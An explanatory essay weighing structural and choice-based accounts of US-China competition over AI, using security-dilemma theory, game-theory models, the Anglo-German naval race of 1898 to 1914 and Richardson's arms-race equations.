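# Whether great-power competition over AI is fixed by structure or made by leaders' choices

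## The two claims and the reasoning behind them

Great-power competition over artificial intelligence (AI) is the contest among the strongest states, today mainly the United States and China, to lead in AI and to deny rivals the military and economic advantages it may bring. Some argue that the international system causes this competition, which would exist whoever governed in Washington and Beijing. Others argue that governments and companies created it through their decisions and could limit it by making different ones. The cause matters for policy. If no leaders could avoid the race, pursuing mutual restraint would give the rival time to gain ground. But telling leaders that the race is inevitable makes them more likely to continue it if it results from their own choices.

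The structural explanation holds that the international system produces the race. It derives states' behaviour from anarchy, the distribution of power and the available technology, regardless of who governs. Anarchy here means the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce their agreements. The opposing view explains the race mainly by leadership choice, meaning decisions that another leader in the same position could plausibly have made differently.

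Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued for the structural view in early 2025 on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. He said that one law can bind all the American AI companies, but that the United States and China live in a "Hobbesian international anarchy". The philosopher Thomas Hobbes described life without government as a war of all against all. Amodei said that two adversarial states would "by default" race to build the technology as fast as they could.

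The other side takes its slogan from a paper that predates the AI competition, *Anarchy is What States Make of it*. In it, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (1992) argued that if states have to fend for themselves in a hostile system, their own conduct made it hostile. Applied to AI, the claim is that limits on chip sales, national AI plans and company launch schedules are decisions that the people responsible could have made differently.

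Few people hold either view without qualification. In the same interview, Amodei conceded that treaties might make things "10% safer", and that a convincing demonstration of danger to civilisation might change the situation. So the open question is how much choice leaders have, and in which situations.

### Rivalry, competition and unsafe racing

Much of the argument goes wrong because people use one name for three different claims. The first is that the United States and China will be rivals, each treating the other's power as a threat. The second is that they will compete over AI in particular. The third and strongest is that they must race unsafely, skipping precautions that each would take if it were alone. The plentiful evidence for rivalry does not show that unsafe racing is unavoidable, though people often present it as if it did.

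Amodei's own proposal was for the United States to stay ahead of China, partly through export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. With a two-year lead, he suggested, American developers might spend six months making their systems safe and still be ahead. The two countries would still be rivals and still compete over AI, but the leading side would not have to cut corners. The plan depends on the leader choosing to use its lead this way, and Amodei himself said the idea might be futile. Cutting off China's access to chips also gives its government a new reason to think the United States means it harm.

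Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives an older example from nuclear strategy, in which two hostile superpowers both keep their missiles on submarines. One side's submarine missiles cannot destroy the other side's submarines, so each government can decide how many it needs for retaliation and ignore the other's total. The two remain enemies, but neither has a military reason to match the other's building. This removes what drives an arms race, a competitive build-up in which each side's effort is largely a response to the other's.

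Jervis then raised an objection to his own example. If leaders believe that warhead totals display resolve, or that allies read them that way, they will race even when the extra warheads do nothing. He answered that such beliefs came largely from the American strategic debate, so American officials could change them. The example illustrates the wider dispute, since the technology permitted both sides to stop, but whether they did depended partly on what influential people told each other about warhead numbers.

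### From anarchy to competition

The modern structural argument belongs to neorealism, a school of international relations whose founding text is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Earlier realists had blamed human nature for power politics. Waltz set human nature and domestic politics aside and asked what the arrangement of states would produce by itself. John Mearsheimer carried the reasoning further in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Its steps are these:

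1. No authority stands above states, so a state in danger has nobody it can count on to rescue it.
2. Every great power can do others serious harm, and no government can be sure what another intends. Nor would certainty about today settle the matter. As Jervis pointed out, leaders cannot bind their successors, and a state content with its position now may become discontented later.
3. A wrong guess can cost a state its independence. Governments therefore provide for their own safety, which neorealists call self-help.
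4. Capabilities are easier to observe than intentions, so governments plan against what a rival could do. This makes relative power the thing to watch. An agreement that enriches both sides may still alarm the one that gains less.
5. States that ignore these pressures lose ground, and the rest copy the states that succeed.

In the structural argument, competition doesn't depend on any leader having bad intentions. Waltz compared the international system to a market, where firms that care only about surviving end up competing on price even though none of them wants low prices. If the structural argument is right and AI adds substantially to military and economic strength, great powers will compete over it whether their leaders are democrats or autocrats, hawks or conciliators.

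Waltz and Mearsheimer start from much the same premises but disagree about how hard great powers will compete. Mearsheimer concluded that a great power is safest when it dominates, and so looks for chances to gain power at its rivals' expense. This position is called offensive realism, and Charles Glaser, a political scientist who rejects it, names Mearsheimer's book as its fullest statement. Waltz thought that states mostly want enough power to be safe, since a state that grabs for more will unite others against it. His followers are called defensive realists. If careful theorists can derive both limited and unlimited competition from anarchy, then anarchy alone does not settle which one occurs, and an argument that it leads to an all-out AI race needs a further premise.

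An unsafe race would require further, fairly specific premises. Leaders would have to believe that a small lead brings large and lasting gains, that precautions take more time than the lead provides, and that haste is less dangerous than coming second. Each of these premises is about a technology or what people believe about it.

### The security dilemma

The best-developed account of when anarchy affects how states behave starts from the security dilemma, in which what one state does to be safer makes another less safe, even if neither wants to attack. John Herz coined the term in 1950. He wrote in a book the following year, quoted in Brown's *An Exploration of the Nascent AI Race Dynamics*, that groups that fear attack build up power to escape the power of others, but never feel entirely secure. Their neighbours see this power and feel threatened in turn.

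Jervis gave the idea its standard form. He observed that a nervous person can bar the windows or move to a quieter district without threatening law-abiding people, but states seldom have such harmless options. A navy large enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open was also large enough to threaten any country with a coast or overseas trade, whatever British ministers intended.

He then asked what makes the dilemma severe or mild, and identified two conditions. One is the offence-defence balance, or how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Jervis measured it partly by whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. Suppose it takes fifty cents. If a rival adds $100 million of offensive forces, the state answers with $50 million, and if the rival treats that as a threat in turn, it needs only $25 million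 to restore its position. The responses keep shrinking, and the total build-up levels off at about twice the original sum. If each dollar instead takes $1.50 to offset, every response exceeds the last and the spending has no natural stopping point. (The figures are only illustrative, but the mechanism is the one Jervis described.) The balance also affects crises, because even a peaceful government has a reason to strike first when doing so brings a large advantage.

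His other condition is whether governments can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. If they can, a state that wants only safety can buy arms that protect it without threatening others, and a state that buys offensive arms reveals that it wants more than safety. The two conditions combine to give four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm like aggressors, and crises reward whoever moves first. | The dilemma exists but is mild. States can usually find levels of arms that leave both fairly safe. |
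| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get warning of attack. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms. |

Jervis thought most of history resembles the mild case at the top right, in which fortifications favour the defender but the armies that support them can also attack. Europe before 1914 came closest to the doubly dangerous case. Its generals and ministers believed the attacker would win quickly, as Prussia had in the 1860s and 1870. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis judged that Europe would have been in the doubly stable case if its leaders had understood the weapons they already had.

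That finding complicates the structural case more than structural writers usually admit. They treat technology as part of the structure, affecting all leaders alike, but leaders respond to the technology they think they have. Mistaken beliefs about it come from military staffs, recent wars and domestic politics, which differ from country to country. The same uncertainty applies to AI, since no major war has yet shown whether it favours offence or defence. In an early attempt to apply the theory, Brown found that Chinese-American competition over AI was not yet a security dilemma but might become one, because a near-term advantage for offence seemed likely. His evidence ends around 2019, so the finding describes only that period.

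### Two games

Game theory can compactly express what each side of the argument assumes. Two states, A and B, each choose between restraint and competition. Each pair in the tables below lists A's payoff first, and payoffs range from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by competing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual competition.

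| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains itself | B competes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A competes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by competing and 3 by holding back. If B competes, A gets 2 by competing and 1 by holding back. A therefore competes whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 2, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. Reassurance doesn't help, because a state that knows its rival will hold back still does better by competing.

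In a stag hunt, each side does best to show restraint if the other does, and to compete if the other competes. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who will catch a stag and eat well if they all keep their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry.

| Stag hunt | B restrains itself | B competes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
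| **A competes** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This game predicts two possible outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. Suppose the numbers measure how much A values each outcome, not just their order, and *p* is the probability that B restrains itself. Restraint then gives A an expected 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and competing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half. If holding back alone is much worse for A, worth −3 instead of 1, the required probability rises to five sixths, about 83 per cent. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint may still compete because neither is 83 per cent sure that the other will hold back.

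Jervis regarded this fear of exploitation as the strongest driver of the security dilemma, and he illustrated it with Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor on the Continent had revealed its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and could not wait, so it meddled in the affairs of smaller states and alarmed them. Geography, a structural factor, pushed the two governments toward different policies.

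Restraint is easier to sustain when states play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Suppose each side restrains itself until the other competes, and then competes in every later round. With the payoffs above, a state that cheats earns 4 instead of 3 once, then 2 instead of 3 in every round after that. It gains nothing overall by cheating if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. If the prize for competing alone rises from 4 to 20, restraint holds only if the state values each round at least 17/18 (about 94 per cent) as much as the one before. The prospects for restraint therefore depend heavily on whether AI could give the leading state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A prize of that kind would outweigh the gains from restraint in later rounds, and winning it might end the repeated game.

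The payoffs in any real case are judgements, and the people who draw up the payoff table can decide the result. Jervis found a British example from 1903, when W. G. Nicholson wrote for the Committee of Imperial Defence about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson considered what would happen if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone built one, and if both did. Britain would gain by building alone and lose badly if only Russia built. If both built, Britain would have spent a lot of money and be no better off than before. He concluded that Britain should build, but he never listed the option that neither should. By his own reckoning, Britain would have been better off if neither built than if both did. Whether Britain would also have preferred that outcome to building alone determines whether its payoffs were those of a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

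Jervis listed several ways governments can change the payoffs. They can make mutual restraint more rewarding, reduce what a cheat could win, or limit the harm from being cheated, for instance by keeping enough in reserve to catch up. Around 1960 some American analysts even argued that the United States would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, because a less vulnerable rival would be less jumpy. Inspection helps by giving warning, and splitting one large bargain into many small ones helps because each side then risks little at any step. But making competition look terrible is risky. If both sides come to see mutual competition as the worst result of all, the game turns into Chicken, in which each tries to stand firm and force the other to give way.

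### Fear or aggression

Game-theory models take each side's aims as given, but governments argue most about what the other side's aims are. Two models interpret the same behaviour in opposite ways. In the spiral model, both sides arm out of fear, and each takes the other's arming as proof of hostility. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of this model, since the spiral can start between states that want only security. In the deterrence model, one side is aggressive, sees restraint as weakness and exploits concessions.

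The two models imply opposite policies, because reassurance breaks a spiral but encourages an aggressor, while firmness stops an aggressor but feeds a spiral. An article from George Washington University on Glaser's theory traces the Cold War dispute between American hawks and doves to their different views of Soviet motives. Hawks thought the Soviet Union wanted to overturn the existing order, while doves thought it was largely insecure and reacting to American threats. Each side could see the same new Soviet missile as evidence for its own view.

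Leaders find it hard to see that other states might fear them. Jervis quoted a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO, in which Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, agreed that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection was evidence that the Soviets were planning aggression. The opposite error has done more harm. British governments in the 1930s wanted to avoid the spiral they blamed for the First World War, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

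The deterrence and spiral models do not match up neatly with the two sides of the dispute over structure and choice. Someone who says that America must race because the Chinese Communist Party seeks domination is making a deterrence argument based on the aims of one government. Under a different Chinese government, the reason for racing might vanish. The spiral model is more structural because it doesn't require an aggressor, but it allows that leaders who understand the spiral could dampen it. Hawks who appeal to both "the nature of great powers" and "the nature of this regime" are giving two explanations, and only the first would still apply if the regime changed.

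### Replies to the structural argument

Wendt disputed the step from anarchy to self-help. He argued that states cannot work out whom to fear from the absence of a world government alone. American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, though both are weaker neighbours of the United States. British missiles do not worry Washington the way Soviet missiles did. The distribution of power explains how states behave only when combined with what they have learned to expect from each other's conduct.

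Alexander Wendt imagined a visit from an alien civilisation. If the aliens arrived with a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, people would treat them as enemies. If one ship arrived with what seemed to be a message of peace, people would stay alert but probably answer in kind. Nobody would attack at once merely because the aliens might. Each gesture and response builds expectations, and after enough rounds these harden into friendship, indifference or enmity. Self-help is one of the patterns that can result, and once it exists it feels like a fact of nature.

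Wendt conceded that a single predatory state can force the rest to defend themselves, since anarchy offers no guarantee against it, and that established hostility is hard to undo. A state that tries to change the relationship through unilateral concessions will be exploited and give up if the other does not respond. He also set domestic politics aside and admitted that it might matter more than dealings between states. These points matter a great deal for the United States and China, which are long past a first encounter. Showing that past conduct created their distrust does not show that either government can now end it. Decades of such conduct may constrain a new president much as structure does.

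Glaser stays closer to the structural school. In his 1994 article, *Realists as Optimists: Cooperation as Self-Help*, he accepts anarchy, self-interest and self-help but denies that they make states generally prefer competition. A state that races may lose, and even if it keeps up, it may make its rival so insecure that the rival becomes more dangerous. When those risks outweigh the risk of being cheated, a state concerned only with its own safety should prefer an arms agreement. The balance of these risks depends on power, on whether attack or defence is easier, and on what each state believes about the other's motives. Glaser also thought that racing can be sensible for a peaceful state under three conditions, all of which advocates of racing on AI could claim are met: when attack is easier than defence, when a declining power faces a rising one, or when a new technology makes the leader's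 existing weapons obsolete.

In his 1997 article, as Brown summarises it, Glaser considered three objections to the theory of the security dilemma and found merit in only one, that "greedy" states, which want more than safety, cause many of the conflicts that theorists attribute to fear. Mearsheimer, writing in *Security Studies* about the book in which Glaser later developed his theory, complained that the theory is normative rather than explanatory, because it tells states how they ought to behave when great powers have often behaved otherwise. If Mearsheimer is right, Glaser has shown that leaders had a better option, but they rarely took it. That would support the choice side's claim that restraint was possible, but give little reason to expect it often.

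Glaser's whole account depends on states learning each other's motives, and the political scientist Andrew Kydd made the main contribution on how they can do this. His article *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) argued that states which want only security can usually find ways to recognise each other. His later work concentrated on costly signals, which are acts that carry information about a state's intentions because a state with hostile aims would be unlikely to take them. An aggressor can easily speak of peace, but giving up forces suited to a surprise attack may be a costly signal, because doing so hurts a state planning an attack far more than a state with no such plan.

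Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be peaceful, and so restrain itself, or aggressive, and so compete. In the harsher stag hunt above, A needed to be 83 per cent confident before it could safely hold back, so at 50 per cent it competes. Now B makes a concession that nine in ten peaceful states would make but only one in ten aggressive states would. A's confidence should rise to 90 per cent, which makes restraint its better choice. A friendly speech that both kinds of state would make equally often leaves A's confidence at 50 per cent. But a concession big enough to convince a rival will also hurt the state that makes it if the rival turns out to be aggressive. Kydd's mechanism works only if one leader is willing to take that risk and the other notices the concession.

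### Evidence that would tell the two apart

If structure fixes the competition, different leaders under the same pressures should act alike. A new government should keep its predecessor's programme, whatever it promised in opposition, and rivals with very different political systems should respond to the same technology in the same way. If leaders' choices make the competition, a country's behaviour should change when its leader changes but the pressures stay the same, or governments in similar positions should choose different policies.

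History rarely provides cases in which leaders differ but circumstances don't. Britain and France faced the same Germany in the 1920s, and France took the harder line. Jervis attributed this to France's greater sense of threat and greater willingness to make sacrifices for security. But France shared a land border with Germany, while Britain had the Channel, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the people in charge. Changes of leader within a country pose the same problem. A country in economic distress may choose a conciliatory leader because it can no longer afford to compete, in which case the distress caused both the change of leader and the change of policy.

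A second mistake is to infer the strength of the pressures from the outcome. If a race proves that the pressure was strong and an agreement proves that it was weak, no event could count against the structural view. The pressures have to be judged from things an observer could have known beforehand, such as industrial capacity, geography, the state of the weapons and the means of checking that the other side is keeping an agreement. People who emphasize choice can make a similar mistake by imagining a wiser leader and treating the restraint he would have shown as an option. An option counts only if someone with influence at the time proposed it, with the information then available, and could plausibly have got it adopted.

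Mistaken beliefs should be treated the same way. If nearly every informed person in several countries shared the mistake, any likely leader would have acted on it, so it worked much like a structural pressure. But if well-placed advisers disputed it at the time, the leader who sided with one group made a choice. American officials who argued over the hydrogen bomb faced the same Soviet Union, yet some thought the American margin of safety was large enough to do without a crash programme, while others expected catastrophe if the Russians built the bomb first.

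## The British and German battleship race, 1898 to 1914

Between 1898 and 1914 Germany tried to build a battle fleet so strong that Britain would not dare to fight it, and Britain responded by building faster. People often cite the race as an example of two powers arming because neither could safely stop, a description that fits Britain fairly well but Germany badly. Germany had done without such a fleet for decades, and some of its own leaders wanted to limit this one.

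### The fleet laws and the risk theory

In the late 1890s Britain had 29 first-class battleships and Germany had four. British policy was to keep a navy at least as large as the next two combined, which were then the French and Russian navies. Britain had good reason for this policy, because by 1900 its people got 58 per cent of their calories from overseas, and an enemy that controlled the surrounding seas could starve them.

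German policy changed in 1897, when Kaiser Wilhelm II put Rear Admiral Alfred Tirpitz in charge of the Imperial Naval Office. The Reichstag, Germany's elected parliament, had recently refused most of the cruisers the Kaiser wanted. Tirpitz asked it for a law that fixed the size of the fleet and the age at which each ship would be replaced. After that, the deputies could hardly refuse the annual funding without breaking their own law. The first fleet law, of March 1898, provided for 19 battleships. The whole programme cost 58 million marks a year (nearly £3 million), according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. Early in 1899 Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee that nobody intended a further plan, though he had begun work on one in November 1898. A second law, in June 1900, raised the total to 38 battleships.

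Tirpitz chose battleships because he thought cruiser raids on British trade were hopeless. In a letter of February 1896, *The Fleet and Anglo-German Relations*, he wrote that Britain would quickly cut off German cruisers, since it had ports everywhere and Germany had none abroad. The remaining option was a fleet concentrated in the North Sea. It could be smaller than Britain's, as long as it was large enough that Britain, even after beating it, would have lost too many ships to be safe from other naval powers. Germans called this the risk theory. Tirpitz expected the risk to make Britain treat Germany as an equal and perhaps even seek an alliance.

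His staff calculated in a draft memorandum, the Imperial Naval Office's *The “Risk Fleet”* (1900), that the German battle fleet would rise from one third of British strength to two thirds. They argued that Britain could not respond by expanding its own fleet at the German rate, because it had so many old ships to replace and so much trouble finding sailors.

The risk theory also assumed that Britain would stay on bad terms with France and Russia and keep its ships scattered around the world. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and between the two agreements Japan destroyed most of the Russian fleet. From 1904 Admiral John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, brought much of the British fleet back to home waters. The German fleet was a tempting target until it was ready, and German leaders feared that Britain would destroy it in harbour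 without warning, as it had attacked the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807.

### HMS *Dreadnought* and the scare of 1909

In February 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster than earlier battleships and carried ten heavy guns instead of four. It made every older battleship second-rate. Britain owned most of those, so its lead in the ships that now mattered was much smaller. Fisher's critics blamed him for this, but the United States and Japan were already preparing similar ships, and Britain could not have prevented the change by waiting.

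The new design disrupted German battleship building, and German yards began no battleship between the summer of 1905 and July 1907. To match Britain, Germany had to pay for much larger ships and widen the canal between the Baltic and the North Sea. Tirpitz (1920) wrote in *England and the German Fleet* that the British had forced this expense on all the world's navies. But he had decided to match the new ships without consulting the chancellor, the foreign ministry or the treasury, any of which might have asked whether the risk theory still made sense.

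Another fleet law in 1908 raised the building rate from three large ships a year to four for the next four years. Tirpitz insisted that the law added no ships to the fleet because it only shortened the ships' service life. This was formally true, but retiring old battleships sooner meant getting dreadnoughts sooner, which were the ships the British were counting.

Until then the British government had wanted to spend less. The Liberals preferred social reform, and in December 1907 the Admiralty, which ran the navy, had proposed only two large ships for the following year. After the new German law it asked for at least six. David Lloyd George, who ran the treasury, and Winston Churchill, then the trade minister, resisted. But in the autumn of 1908 Britain's naval attaché in Berlin told London that the Germans were building an extra battleship. A shipyard in Danzig had asked for its 1909 contract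 early to avoid laying off workers, but many in Britain believed Germany was secretly speeding up construction. The Conservatives campaigned on the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait." The cabinet compromised on four ships, with four more if they proved necessary, and then ordered all eight.

The table gives the dreadnoughts each country began under its yearly programmes. It includes battle cruisers, which had similar guns but more speed and less armour, and leaves out three ships that Australia, New Zealand and the Malay States paid for.

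| Programme year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | 4 | 0 |
| 1906–07 | 3 | 2 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 |
| 1912–13 | 4 | 2 |
| 1913–14 | 5 | 3 |
| **Total** | **39** | **26** |

British building rose sharply after Germany's 1908 naval law. German building stayed at four ships a year when Britain ordered eight, and then fell, as the law had scheduled. So Britain was reacting to Germany's programme, while Germany followed a timetable that it changed only occasionally, as it did after the *Dreadnought*.

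Britain won the race because it could raise more money for ships. Its annual naval budget rose from about £32 million in 1908–09 to more than £50 million in 1914–15, while Germany's rose from roughly £17 million to £23 million over much the same period. Lloyd George paid for the ships with new taxes in the "People's Budget" of 1909, which set off a constitutional crisis with the House of Lords. Germany's national debt had doubled between 1900 and 1908, and the Reichstag resisted new taxes. Bernhard von Bülow, the chancellor who had supported the fleet from the start, came to doubt that Germany could afford both Europe's largest army and its second-largest navy. He resigned in July 1909. The historian Dirk Bönker, in 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), judges that Britain had won almost as soon as the race began, and that clear-headed people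 in both countries knew it.

### Failed talks and Germany's turn to its army

Bülow's successor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted an agreement with Britain, as did most of the civilian foreign policy elite. But Tirpitz had the Kaiser's support and could block any deal. In the summer of 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir to put pressure on France. Britain supported France, and Germany backed down. Tirpitz argued that only a new naval law would restore Germany's standing, while Bethmann feared that such a law would lead to war.

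While Germany was preparing that law, the British war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin on 8 and 9 February 1912. The British wanted a substantial cut in German building, and the Germans wanted Britain to promise neutrality in any war in which Germany was not the aggressor. Britain was already ahead at sea and saw no reason to secure its lead with a promise that might leave France to fight alone. Tirpitz cut the planned additions from three ships to two, spread over many years, and the law passed.

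The Haldane talks stalled mainly over what each government would have to concede to limit building, and much less over fear of cheating. They never found terms that both governments preferred to continued building, so the situation was not even a prisoner's dilemma. Bönker concludes in 1914-1918-online that the talks had no chance of success because neither side would sign anything to its disadvantage.

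In March 1912 Churchill, who had taken charge of the Admiralty in October 1911, told Parliament that if Germany began none of its three large ships in 1913, Britain would begin none of its five. He proposed this "naval holiday" again in 1913. German leaders turned it down because they did not want to interrupt a schedule fixed by law or leave their shipyards idle. Bönker calls such proposals propaganda. Whatever Churchill intended, Germany could learn little about British aims from the offer. Britain would have kept its lead and saved money, so even a government planning to attack Germany could have made the same proposal.

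The threat on land slowed German battleship building. Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan and enlarging its army, and the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913 weakened the position of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Germany passed large army laws in both years. Its total defence budget rose from £68 million in 1912 to £95 million in 1913, while the navy's share shrank. In 1912 Britain also dropped its plan to seek a decisive battle and decided to rely on blockade, according to another article in 1914-1918-online. This left Germany's fleet of little use, since it was built to make battle too damaging for Britain.

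The structural account explains well how the race ended without a treaty. Growing danger from Russia and a lack of money changed German policy, even though the Kaiser and Tirpitz, who had made that policy, were both still in office when the building rate fell.

### Pressure and choice

Tirpitz gave one of the clearest structural accounts of how the race began. Germany had become a great industrial and trading country, and Britain could cut off German overseas trade whenever it liked. Tirpitz argued that Germany could have won British friendship only by becoming a poor agricultural country again. On this view, the fleet was a reasonable precaution and British hostility came from commercial jealousy. A British sympathiser can accept this structural argument and add that a dominant naval power will naturally resist any challenger close to its coast.

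But Bismarck, chancellor until 1890, built no such fleet, and Germany launched no battleships from 1886 to 1890. Weapons and Warfare quotes him as calling the British navy "the greatest factor for peace in Europe" in 1889. His successor, Leo von Caprivi, had run the navy from 1883 to 1888. He expected Germany to win or lose its next war on land, against France and Russia, and wanted a navy mainly to defend the coast.

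Germany's growth explains part of the difference. Its steel output overtook Britain's during the 1890s, and it had more trade and colonies to protect than in Bismarck's day. Almost any German government around 1900 would probably have wanted a better navy. The 1898 law could be seen as this kind of modernisation, and it worried few people in London. But Caprivi left office in October 1894, less than four years before that law, and growth over so short a time cannot explain a programme aimed at two thirds of British strength. Growth also doesn't explain why Germany chose Britain as its target. By 1894 France and Russia had become allies, which left Germany in a worse position on land than under Bismarck. A government responding only to the distribution of power would have put its new wealth into the army, yet Germany enlarged its army only modestly between 1893 and 1912.

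Germany also had a naval alternative to battleships. The Kaiser had asked for 36 cruisers in 1895, and Tirpitz had to persuade him that cruisers were useless. Later, Bülow questioned the battleship programme, Germany's ambassador in London warned that it was turning Britain against Germany, and Bethmann tried to trade it away. One standard for judging such alternatives is that an option counts only if influential people proposed it at the time. By that standard, Germany could have built a different fleet in 1898 and a smaller one after 1908. It did neither because the Kaiser made the decision and sided with Tirpitz.

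Other scholars emphasise German society rather than the two men. Volker Berghahn, in *Germany and the Approach of War in 1914* (1973), argued that the fleet also had a domestic purpose. As a popular national project, voted years in advance, it was meant to rally the middle classes to the monarchy, weaken the Reichstag's control over spending and help contain the socialists. Jack Snyder, in *Myths of Empire* (1991), described a bargain between interest groups in which heavy industry and the navy got ships and landowners got tariffs on imported grain. Together these policies antagonised both Britain and Russia, which no single group had intended.

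Berghahn and Snyder help explain why Tirpitz won votes for the fleet and why the buildup was hard to stop. Their accounts don't fit neatly on either side of the argument between structure and choice, since a domestic coalition can constrain a chancellor almost as tightly as a foreign threat. But Britain had its own navy league, shipbuilders and nationalist newspapers, so pressure groups alone can't explain why Germany challenged the leading naval power. The German coalition also limited the fleet by refusing the taxes to pay for it.

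*The Struggle for Recognition in International Relations* (2019), by Michelle Murray, explains the race mainly by Germany's wish for status. The fleet made Germany less secure, which is hard to explain if states pursue safety. Murray argues that German leaders wanted other countries to recognise Germany as a world power, and that battleships were the accepted mark of one. Britain treated Germany's claim to that status as a threat, which made German leaders more determined. Murray contrasts this with the United States, whose rise Britain came to accept. The comparison also weakens Tirpitz's claim about trade jealousy, since American industry was growing even faster than German industry. But it isn't a clean test, because the American fleet was an ocean away.

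These motives can overlap. Ganz notes in *Colonial Policy and the Imperial German Navy* that many historians who think Germany built the fleet mainly for domestic aims also see it as a tool of expansion at Britain's expense.

British leaders had much less choice. They could decide how many ships to order and how soon, but had little choice about whether to stay ahead. The Liberals wanted to cut naval spending, yet they ordered eight dreadnoughts in a single year. Churchill opposed the shipbuilding plans as trade minister, then demanded more ships once he ran the navy. When critics of a policy adopt it after becoming responsible for it, the pressure behind it is probably strong.

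### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, tried to describe arms races mathematically. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, sets out his model. Let *x* and *y* be the arms of two countries, measured for instance in millions of pounds a year. They change over time *t* as follows:

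*dx/dt = ky − αx + g*

*dy/dt = lx − βy + h*

The first line gives how fast the first country's arms grow. This rate rises with the rival's arms (*ky*) and falls with the burden of the country's own arms (*αx*). The constant *g* stands for grievance, and is positive if the country is dissatisfied and negative if it is content. The second line does the same for the rival.

Setting both speeds to zero gives the point at which neither side changes its arms:

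*x₀ = (βg + kh) / (αβ − kl)*, *y₀ = (lg + αh) / (αβ − kl)*

Arms settle at this point if *αβ > kl*, meaning the two countries' sensitivity to cost outweighs their sensitivity to each other's arms. If *αβ < kl*, arms move away from it.

Suppose the two countries are identical, with *α* = *β* = 1 and a grievance of 20 each. The table compares a mild reaction to the rival (*k* = *l* = 0.5) with a strong one (*k* = *l* = 1.5).

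| Arms on each side | Yearly growth, mild reaction | Yearly growth, strong reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +10 | +30 |
| 40 | 0 | +40 |
| 60 | −10 | +50 |

If each side reacts mildly to the other's arms, both end up at an arms level of 40 wherever they start, but if they react strongly, arms grow faster the higher they get. These cases behave like Jervis's fifty-cent and $1.50 examples, respectively.

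If the reaction stays strong but both countries are content, with *g* = *h* = −20, the balance point is again 40. If both start at 30, they disarm. If both start at 50, arms grow by 5 a year at first and then faster, though neither country has a grievance. Richardson thought this happened in practice, and that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions comes from defensiveness.

Richardson tested the model on the budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He assumed that the two alliances reacted alike, which let him add their equations together. Growth in total spending should then form a straight line when plotted against the total. The four countries spent £199.2 million in 1909, then £204.8, £214.9, £238.7 and £289.0 million in the following years, so the yearly increases were £5.6, £10.1, £23.8 and £50.3 million. Plotted against average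 spending in each interval, these four points lie very close to a line with a slope of about 0.73. The slope estimates *k* − *α*, and since it is positive, the race was unstable. The line reaches zero growth at about £195 million, slightly below the 1909 total. Richardson interpreted this as the amount of spending that goodwill between the alliances, which he measured by their trade, could just have offset.

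The fit is striking, but it rests on four data points and leaves out Britain, so it isn't direct evidence about the naval race. Pooling the countries also hides what each one did. French and Russian spending together rose from £115.3 million to £127.8 million between 1909 and 1911, but German spending fell from £63.1 million to £62.5 million. Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that spending would also accelerate if each country's arms industry were pushing it up at home and neither country responded to the other. Smith also reports that later researchers found little evidence of stable equations of this kind in military spending.

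Richardson called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and he never claimed that they left governments no choice. The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts, which leaders can influence. For instance, if British ministers had known in 1909 why the Danzig yard wanted its contract early, they would have had less reason to order all eight ships.

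### The race and the outbreak of war

By 1914 the naval race was no longer the main quarrel between Britain and Germany, and the two governments had agreed the terms of a colonial settlement. Relations improved while Germany was putting its money into the army, which suggests that the fleet was not the reason. Tirpitz later cited the better relations as proof that his fleet had kept the peace.

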